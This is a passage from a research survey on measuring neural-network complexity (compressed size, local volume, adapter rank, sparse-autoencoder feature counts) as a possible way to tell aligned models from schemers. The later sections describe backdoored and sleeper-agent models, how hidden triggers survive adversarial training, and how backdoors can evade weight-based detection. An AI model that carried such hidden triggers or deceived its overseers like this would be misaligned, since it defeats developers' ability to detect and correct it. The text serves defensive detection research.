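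Simply compressing the weights with an ordinary file compressor, bzip2, gives almost the same size throughout training, because the weights are full of random detail left over from initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove whatever detail the loss doesn't depend on:

1. Approximate each weight matrix with smaller ones, where this saves space.
2. Round the resulting numbers to a grid.
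3. Reject the result if the loss has changed by more than the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, compress it with bzip2 and record the file size.
5. Repeat with other approximations and grids, and keep the smallest file.

This is a *rate-distortion* measure, where the rate is the number of bits and the distortion is the change in loss. It gives an upper bound on the network's complexity. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

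The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell when they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (a pressure that keeps weights small or simple) never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. This is better evidence than the Pythia correlation for the claim that compressibility can distinguish two solutions with equal training accuracy.

The result depends on the compressor, though. With quantisation alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall no longer appeared for addition and subtraction in networks regularised only by weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The main experiments also used a training penalty that makes weight matrices easier to approximate with smaller ones. The compressor exploits the same property, so the penalty may have directly caused part of the fall.

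*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) introduces QuBD, which quantises a network, splits the resulting numbers into layers of bits, and estimates the complexity of each layer of bits from simulations of simple computers. It can be used on networks too large for earlier estimators of this kind.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, apply the online code described earlier for probes to the whole network, training it on growing blocks of data. This avoids compressing the weights. The *regret* is the number of bits this code needs for the labels minus the number needed by someone who already has the final network. In the earlier worked example, the regret was the extra bits needed to learn the rule.

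Yang and colleagues prove that, when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights, under a code based on the training procedure. In image classifiers, regret correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. But regret depends only on predictions about the training labels, so an aligned model and a schemer that made the same predictions throughout training would have the same regret.

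### Local volume

Quantisation indirectly measures how much a network's weights can change without much effect on its behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, try to measure this directly. They start with a trained network, the *anchor*, and consider all the parameter settings that can be reached from it in a straight line without the behaviour changing much. They measure the change in behaviour with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one set of output probabilities differs from another, and usually allow an average of up to 0.01 nats.

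The *local volume* is the probability that a random initialisation of the network would land in this neighbourhood. Its negative logarithm is a description length. Unlike the LLC, this measures the size of the volume, so it includes the constant c. Measuring it requires inputs but no labels, and the anchor doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by choosing a random direction, moving along it until the KL divergence reaches the cutoff, and recording the distance. In a network with N parameters, a neighbourhood of radius r has a volume proportional to r^N, so they raise the distance to the power N, adjust for the initial distribution, and average over many directions.

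In high dimensions, the longest directions dominate this average. With a million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer counts about 10^4,321 times as much. Random sampling almost never finds the longest directions, so the estimates are usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. *Preconditioning* reduces the problem by sampling more often from directions in which the network is less sensitive, then correcting for this bias. For large networks, the information about sensitivity comes from Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient.

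The volume estimates can easily be too small but are hardly ever too large. The chance of overestimating the true volume by a factor of 10^100, a barely noticeable error at this scale, is at most 1 in 10^100. Larger estimates are therefore better. Each estimate is in effect a lower bound on the volume and an upper bound on the description length, so comparing two estimates does not establish which true volume is larger.

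For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a local volume of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, while storing every weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take only about 1 billion bits. Either the volume estimate is still much too small, or the initial distribution makes a poor code for weights that training has moved a long way.

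The volume also shrank with the cutoff about as quickly as in a regular model, where the exponent is N/2 for a model with N parameters. Here N/2 is about 15 million, while LLC estimates for the Pythia family are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of training loss, or from their initial distribution. The estimator could also contribute, because almost every random direction changes some sensitive weights. The KL divergence then grows quadratically along that direction, so the estimated exponent will tend to be N/2 even if many other directions are flat.

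### A classifier trained to generalise badly

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still did well on the training images but generalised badly. This is not a backdoor, because no special feature of an input triggers the bad behaviour.

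At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as Scherlis and Belrose had predicted for a more complex network. But for much of training its volume was larger than the normal network's. It became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on ordinary test images and on the poison images diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think the extra term just held back learning early on, which kept the volume large. Volume therefore depends on both how complex a solution is and how much the network has learned, as the LLC and quantisation do in the Pythia experiments.

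The final difference was visible even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. If this held more generally, researchers could detect hidden complexity without knowing which inputs reveal it. Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume would eventually help find backdoors and scheming.

Later tests by the research group EleutherAI were discouraging. They applied the method to POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding large amounts of noise to the activations changed the misaligned models more than the aligned ones, which made it possible to tell them apart. Adding noise to the weights changed the misaligned models slightly less on average, the opposite of what researchers would expect if deception needed more precise weights. Local volume was a mediocre detector of misalignment, whether a larger or a smaller volume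 was treated as the sign of it.

The group also tried using local volume to spot individual inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. Treating inputs with small volumes as suspicious gave an average score of 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Simple methods based on activations scored about 0.75. The group decided not to pursue this line of research.

In another experiment, EleutherAI trained different kinds of network on modular addition. Networks using ReLU had similar volumes to those using GELU, a smoother alternative, but more of the GELU networks grokked. The volume at the end of training was a poor predictor of how a network had learned.

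### Does training find the largest regions?

Local volume could still matter if training tends to find solutions that occupy more parameter space. This idea, called the *volume hypothesis*, is close to Hubinger's proposal to count parameter settings instead of functions. Recent tests partially support the hypothesis.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, too many to list every combination, so the researchers used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many combinations gave each level of training and test accuracy. They then compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted all the training data with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

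With 30 training examples, gradient descent had a clear advantage over random sampling, but the advantage generally shrank as the dataset grew to 300 and 600 examples. This suggests that volume explains more of the outcome when there is more data, at least in networks this small.

The largest low-loss region of parameter space may not contain the best solution. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the region around each one where the loss on a small dataset stayed low. Networks trained on the small dataset had larger regions than those trained on much more data, but generalised far worse. Adding even about 3% mislabelled examples to the training data usually made the regions smaller too, so a small region does not show whether a network has learned a better rule or a worse one.

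They also found that volume fell steadily during grokking while accuracy on new problems rose. Measured by volume, the network that had learned the rule was more complex than the one that had memorised, the opposite of what DeMoss and colleagues found using compressed size. The experiments used different networks, so the results are not directly comparable, but volume and compressed size may not measure the same thing.

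### The size of a change

If a goal appears during fine-tuning, the complexity of the whole network may matter less than how much the network has to change. The *intrinsic dimension* of a fine-tuning task is the smallest number of directions in parameter space that training needs to reach a chosen level of performance. In one result that Urdshals and colleagues cite, adjusting 200 numbers was enough to bring a RoBERTa model with 335 million parameters to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

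*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) gives a more practical version. Developers keep a weight matrix W fixed and train an *adapter*, the product of two thin matrices B and A, which is added to W. The smaller dimension they share is the adapter's *rank*. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has 8,192. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest rank at which the loss comes within a tolerance ε of its target.

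The rank an adapter needs can be very low. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports that a rank-1 adapter with 676,416 parameters, 0.09% of the model, solved all 128 problems in one spatial reasoning test and between 196 and 199 of 200 in another. Removing the worked solutions from the training examples reduced accuracy, but cutting the rank from 16 to 1 did little harm. A failure at low rank could therefore come from poor training data rather than the complexity of the task.

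Rank also doesn't measure size in bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) measures the length of the shortest program that, given a model's weights, reaches a certain score on a task. The program can contain a compressed prompt, an adapter, or data for further fine-tuning, so all three can be compared by length. For some tasks, about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. At 16 bits per number, the rank-1 spatial reasoning adapter would take about 1.35 megabytes, nine times as much.

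The length of the program needed to adapt a model depends heavily on the starting model. With models fresh from pretraining, reaching the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After developers had fine-tuned the models further, much shorter programs achieved the same results. The same goal could therefore take a much longer program to add to one model than to another, so a ranking of aligned and deceptive goals by this measure would apply only to a particular model at a particular stage of training. One way to try such a ranking is to compare adapters that make a model misbehave with other adapters trained from the same model.

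## Counting features in a sparse dictionary

Bits, rank and volume all describe a network's weights. Another approach is to break the network's activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for one thing, and count how many features a concept uses. If "hydrogen" took one feature and "honesty" took twelve, hydrogen would look like the simpler goal.

### Superposition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so counting neurons doesn't give a count of features. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

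Suppose two neurons have to represent five features, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activations measure 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes this interference and leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their sum points in exactly the direction of feature 2, and the same operation leaves only a weak feature 2.

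Superposition therefore works only when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is active on few inputs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove upper and lower bounds on the error in a simple model of this kind, and the bounds are close when the features are very sparse.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. Let x be a layer's activations on one input. Training repeats three steps:

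1. The encoder computes a strength for each of D features, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. D is usually much larger than the number of neurons.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i.
3. SGD adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many active features, and researchers choose its weight λ. They usually also fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative, the *TopK* SAE, which has no penalty and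 keeps only the k strongest features on each input.

This loss has no term that rewards meaningful features, but many of the resulting features make sense to people. Some researchers therefore hoped that a large enough SAE would list the features a network really uses.

### Three different counts

People use "number of features" for three quantities. The *dictionary size*, D, is the number the researcher chooses before training. The number of *active features*, L0, is how many have a nonzero strength on a typical input, and depends mostly on λ or k. The *feature count* of a concept is how many features a classifier needs to tell whether the concept is present.

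The number of features in a dictionary and the average number active at once can vary independently. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty. The largest had 98,304 features, 128 times as many as the smallest, but the average number of active features ranged only from 35 to 44.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use *k-sparse probing* to count the features that represent a concept. They train a linear probe on all the features, keep the k features with the largest weights, and train a new probe on only those. If adding one more feature raises the score sharply, that feature carries part of the concept. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B, the concept "starts with the letter L" was split between two features, one for capitals and one for lower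 case.

Reading this number as the concept's complexity assumes that the dictionary's units belong to the network and not to the particular SAE. If they do, we can specify a concept by naming its features, at log₂ D bits each. With D = 16,384 features in the dictionary, a one-feature concept takes 14 bits and a ten-feature concept takes 140. This would fit Carlsmith's suggestion that a network might store a goal as a pointer to knowledge it already has.

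### A yes-or-no attribute with ten features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAEs on a task whose relevant attributes they already knew. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". One attribute, with two possible values, is whether Mary or John comes first in the opening clause.

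Makelov and colleagues first built features for this task by hand. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change an attribute, they removed the feature for the old value and added the feature for the new one. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they swapped in activations from a sentence that had the new value.

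By contrast, the SAEs they trained on the same task split the name-order attribute into ten or more features at one attention head. Each feature was active on a small group of sentences with the same name order, the groups hardly overlapped, and none of them had a clear meaning. Counting features would make name order, a single yes-or-no fact, look more complex than "starts with the letter L".

SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other sentences found similar splits more often than chance would predict, so the effect is not just training noise. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced it with artificial activations that form two round clouds of points. An ideal SAE would use one feature per cloud, but a randomly initialised SAE with enough features can reach a lower total loss than the ideal one, for any λ and any amount of data. They caution that the SAE hasn't necessarily failed, since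 the attribute may not belong to the sparsest good description of the activations. They also didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively.

The number of features needed to control the model also varied with the SAE's training data. With SAEs trained on the task, editing two to six features could change name order, but with SAEs trained on general web text, changing an attribute noticeably often took 32 or more.

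### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues explain why the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", which takes two active features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs only one active feature and the penalty is smaller. The feature count for "blue" is one in the first dictionary and three in the second, although the network is the same.

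In *feature absorption*, a broad feature remains in the dictionary but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.81, but it was not active on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first feature's did. But it was about five times as strong on this word as the first feature usually is, so it contributed a similar amount. Turning it off greatly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once the "starts with S" part was removed from it.

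The same effect appeared in a test with four artificial features. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could be active only alongside feature 0, one SAE feature combined both directions, and the SAE feature for feature 0 turned off whenever feature 1 was active. This lowered the average number of active SAE features from 0.40 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

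Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it. Absorption makes a feature count ambiguous. "Starts with S" has one main feature, but a complete count would also have to include every word feature that has absorbed it. Absorption also makes it risky to use a single feature to detect a behaviour such as deception, since the feature can work on most examples and miss others for no apparent reason.

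### Changing the dictionary size or the random seed

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already contained something similar. New features usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By that cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

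Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, and it described each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are approximate, explaining only 55% of the variation in the directions. Still, "Einstein" is one feature in the first dictionary and about six in the second, so Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

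Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 32,768 features on a small Pythia model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. With 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

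Many of the features not shared between runs had clear meanings, so any one dictionary misses features that another run would have found. The overlap between runs was higher with the ordinary sparsity penalty than with TopK, and it fell as dictionaries grew. Increasing the dictionary size is therefore not a reliable way to stabilize a feature count.

### Charging for features in bits

If splitting comes from rewarding sparsity alone, one repair is to charge for everything a description uses. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part code for activations, in which a sender transmits the directions once and the feature strengths for each input. They call the version that needs the fewest bits at a fixed reconstruction error an *MDL-SAE*, after minimum description length. The strengths take at most about

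L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per input, where B is the number of bits used for each strength. A bigger dictionary can lower L0, but it makes each active feature more expensive to name.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the total is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, though without the SAE's reconstruction error. The sparsest dictionary would have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, but identifying it takes about 1,999 bits, so the total is about 2,006 bits, more than the 25,000-feature dictionary needs. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

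Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Those with many active features learned small fragments or dense patterns, while those with very few active features learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which several digits can share.

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to split. Suppose features A and B are each either on or off. A feature that is on with probability p costs

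H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. If each is on 10% of the time, sending both costs 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. A split dictionary has three features instead: "A only", "B only" and "both". At most one of them is ever active.

| Both on | Dictionary | Average active features | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | A and B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of the time (independent) | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
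| 9% of the time | A and B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% of the time | A only, B only, both | 0.11 | 0.598 |

When A and B are independent, "A only" and "B only" are each on 9% of the time and "both" is on 1% of the time, so describing them takes 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. Splitting A and B into these three features reduces the number of active features but lengthens the description, so minimising the sparsity penalty would lead to the split and minimising description length would not. When A and B nearly always occur together, the split dictionary gives a much shorter description. The two descriptions are equally long when A and B are both on about 2.5% of the time.

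Keeping a broad feature can also shorten the description. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. Encoding separate features for "bird" and "other animal" takes 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits per input. Encoding "animal" first, and "bird" only if there is an animal, takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits. The second dictionary has a slightly shorter description, but the sparsity penalty would favour the first, which has 0.10 active features per input on average, compared with 0.15.

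This is a good way to choose between dictionaries, but it doesn't turn a feature count into a measure of how complex a concept is, because the number of bits needed to encode a feature depends on how often it is active and not on what it represents. A feature that is active for one input in 1,000 takes 0.011 bits, about a fortieth of what a feature active for one in ten takes. A feature that represents a sign that the model is being tested might take very few bits just because tests are rare.

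### Effective features

Another repair is to give less weight to features that the network hardly uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each feature's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives a share pᵢ. The *effective feature count* is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, F is 1.18. Dividing F by the number of neurons measures superposition. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

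In artificial networks where Bereska and colleagues could calculate superposition directly from the weights, the SAE-based estimate correlated at 0.94 with the direct one. They also trained dictionaries of increasing size on a network that computes three parities of four bits each. The effective count levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing with the dictionary when the penalty was weak. They advise comparing networks analysed in the same way and not relying on the absolute number.

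The method also gives plausible results when its assumptions fail. Reversing or sorting a short sequence needs most features on most inputs, so superposition should not help. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that do these tasks into fewer dimensions. The count never rose above one effective feature per neuron, and further compression ruined performance.

They also tracked the count in a small network that grokked addition modulo 53. The count dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, while the LLC declined more smoothly. The correlation between the two was 0.908. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one network, and the correlation could just reflect a shared trend during training, as it could in the Pythia compression experiments.

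In one layer of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 21,000 features were active at some point, but the effective count was 5,600. Elsewhere the paper puts this layer's count at 10,000. The effective count weights features by their strength, so it hides rare behaviour, as the average loss does in the compression tests. For example, adding a feature with one hundred-thousandth of the total strength would raise a count of 5,600 by about 0.2.

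### Circles, trees and atoms

All of these methods assume that a feature is a single direction, but some concepts may need more. The days of the week, for example, form a loop in GPT-2's activations. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle, which is one feature with two dimensions. Each SAE entry covered a short arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of entries shared the circle. In a simulation with one common feature of this kind and many ordinary ones, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million different features, because most of the entries went to the common one. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped subdividing the feature early.

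Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove when a single feature can pick out a concept, which they treat as a set of examples. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can do this only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from everything else. Other concepts need several features that are all active together only where the concept is present. In two dimensions, enclosing a cluster with other points all around it takes at least three. For a smoothly rounded region, the count also depends on how much error one accepts. By their bound, halving the error takes about twice as many features in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven. In this setting, the count reflects the concept's shape, but also what surrounds it and the chosen tolerance.

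*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. It lets a narrow feature be active only if its broader parent is active, and trains parent and child to reconstruct the activations together. The paper shows that co-occurrence alone isn't enough to identify parents. For example, a feature for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of one active on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on those words. The paper's SAEs matched or outperformed two leading designs on measures of splitting and absorption.

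Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case for stable features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of sparse "atoms". They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. They also prove that SAEs with suitable sparsity recover the most common atoms first and add rarer ones as the SAEs get larger.

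This predicts that features in small dictionaries should also appear in large ones. In tests on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, a standard method without sparsity, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

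Peng and colleagues also found that splitting can reverse. A feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew and then recovered at larger sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed small dictionaries as many active features as the largest one, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from too much sparsity. This conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that adjusting size and sparsity isn't enough. The two groups studied different kinds of model, and neither result shows that a dictionary for a large chat model would recover its atoms.

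Differences in method make Peng and colleagues' results easier to reconcile with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, not different random seeds, and their main test required only the decoder directions to match. They also started from much smaller dictionaries, which should contain mostly common features. A goal that rarely affects behaviour is more likely to be among the features that appear in some dictionaries but not others.

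### Ranking concepts by feature count

Feature counts from different dictionaries can't show that one goal is simpler than another. Counts from the same dictionary are fairer to compare, but they still depend on how common each concept is in the SAE's training data. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a larger dictionary had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. In the smaller dictionary, "hydrogen" might have taken several broad features, such as those for chemistry and gases, and looked more complex than "gold coin". In the larger one, each might have taken one feature.

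To rank the two concepts, researchers could choose equally common examples, use the same accuracy threshold for both, and repeat the count with several dictionary sizes, seeds and levels of sparsity. A consistent ranking would be decent evidence about how easily a classifier can recognise each concept from the network's activations. The count would still measure a form of readout complexity, since a network can recognise hydrogen without having a goal of obtaining it.

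SAE features can still be useful for studying goals. Researchers have used them to help uncover an objective that others had deliberately hidden in a model. This only requires that some feature respond to the objective, no matter how many others also do.

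## The cost of a hidden trigger in a trained network

Researchers can't easily obtain a schemer to measure, so they build *backdoored* networks as a substitute. A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input meets a condition called the *trigger*, and then does whatever the person who planted the backdoor chose. Like a schemer, it can pass every test that omits the trigger.

### How far a backdoor resembles a schemer

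The best-known examples of hidden triggers come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024, so the year stands in for the difference between training and real use. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour.

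A backdoored model differs from a schemer in two big ways. The bad behaviour was in its training data, so learning it lowered the loss. Scheming doesn't lower the loss, because a schemer does exactly what an aligned model does on the training tasks. A backdoored model also needs no goal. It reacts to a cue, and doesn't have to work out that behaving well would serve a goal or watch for tests. Some of the sleeper agents wrote out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, but they learned that reasoning in training too.

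The cost of a trigger is therefore a guide to only one part of a schemer, the switch between good and bad behaviour.

### Does a classifier become more complex when it learns a trigger?

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested this by minimising

(loss on clean images) + β × (loss on triggered images) + λ × (size of the weights).

As β rose from 0 to 1, the classifier gradually learned the backdoor. A larger λ penalises large weights more heavily, which keeps the classifier simpler.

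Most of the experiments used classifiers far simpler than a modern neural network. Three kinds of classifier were linear, and the fourth was a support vector machine (SVM) whose boundary can curve. Each learned to distinguish two kinds of image, such as the digits 7 and 1, from 1,500 examples, with triggers in 10% of the training data. For digits, λ took ten values, from 0.0001 to 100 in the linear classifiers and from 0.1 to 100 in the SVM. The SVM also had a setting γ, which controls how sharply the boundary can bend and took five values from 0.0005 to 0.05.

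The linear classifiers' weights grew as they learned the trigger. The curved SVM behaved the same way when γ was low, but when γ was high and λ was low, it learned the trigger with little change in its weights. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a classifier must become more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already highly complex. The results for the digits 5 and 2 also fit this conclusion, since the clean classifier for that pair was already complex and its weights did not grow.

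Suppose a linear classifier gives an image of a 7 a score of −3 and labels an image a 1 only if the score is above 0. For a trigger of nine bright pixels in a blank corner to change the label to 1, the weight on each pixel must rise from 0 to about 1/3, which adds 9 × (1/3)² = 1 to the sum of squared weights. With 36 pixels, each weight must rise only to about 1/12, which adds 0.25. The larger trigger adds less, which is consistent with Cinà and colleagues' finding that classifiers learn larger triggers faster.

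Some regularised classifiers stayed accurate on clean images and mostly ignored the trigger. So pressure towards small weights can suppress a conditional exception while leaving the main rule intact, which is roughly what someone who expects simplicity to favour aligned models would hope for. But this worked in fewer settings when the trigger was larger or more visible.

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two image networks, with 18 and 50 layers, on ten classes. The table shows how often the trigger worked when it appeared in 5% or 15% of the training images. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 95.7% to 98.9%.

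| Network | Passes through the data | Trigger works, 5% poisoned | Trigger works, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| 18 layers | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| 50 layers | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| 50 layers | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

Bigger networks and longer training both made the trigger work more often, but network size and training time are only stand-ins for complexity. The measure of weight growth applies only to the simpler classifiers, because a weight's importance in a deep network depends on its layer. The table shows that networks with more capacity learn triggers more readily, but not how much of that capacity the trigger uses. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) mentions a similar earlier result, that a model can learn a backdoor only if it has spare memorisation capacity, which large language models have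 plenty of.

### Neurons, layers and changed weights

If a trigger used a small, separate group of neurons, one could count them. Some defences assume something like this. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers, includes several defences that prune "backdoor-related" neurons and one that adds neurons to neutralise them.

Results for language models are less consistent. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports that in toy models, replacing the output of any one block of neurons with its average removed the backdoor, which suggests the behaviour needs every block. By contrast, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that in a 32-layer model no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers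 together were. A model with spare capacity can apparently carry the same behaviour in several places, so disabling parts one at a time makes the behaviour look smaller than it is.

Khilar also examined how fine-tuning changes the weights. The backdoored models agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever the trigger phrase appeared. Khilar subtracted the weights of a trusted reference model, measured how strongly the difference acted on each token in the vocabulary, and compared the scores with those from clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

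The comparison with clean models was essential. Without it, the rankings from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78, so most of the raw change reflects the original model, not what the fine-tuning taught. When Khilar reset every weight examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The weights that reveal a trigger are not necessarily the ones that implement it, so we can't measure the trigger's size by adding up the visible changes.

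The most useful size estimate comes from earlier work cited by Khilar, in which an attack on Llama 3 8B changed about 0.00002% of its parameters, at most a few thousand numbers, and worked 93.5% to 98.3% of the time. At 16 bits per number, adding that trigger to that model takes fewer than 100,000 bits. Like the quantity Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure, this is the length of an addition given the existing weights. It doesn't measure how much of the model's existing knowledge the backdoor relies on.

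No one seems to have published a measurement of the smallest adapter rank that can hold a trigger. Researchers have trained detectors to spot poisoned adapters from their weights, but a detector's success doesn't show what rank the behaviour needs.

There may also be a limit to what any such measurement could find. Khilar cites cryptographic results showing that, in some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect. A complexity measure is itself a test of the weights, so any measure that can be computed efficiently would miss these backdoors. It is less clear that this limit applies to backdoors that come from training data, and another paper Khilar cites argues that it does not.

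### The local learning coefficient of a backdoor

Nobody appears to have published an LLC or local volume for a whole backdoored language model. Scherlis and Belrose measured a badly generalising image classifier, but it had no trigger.

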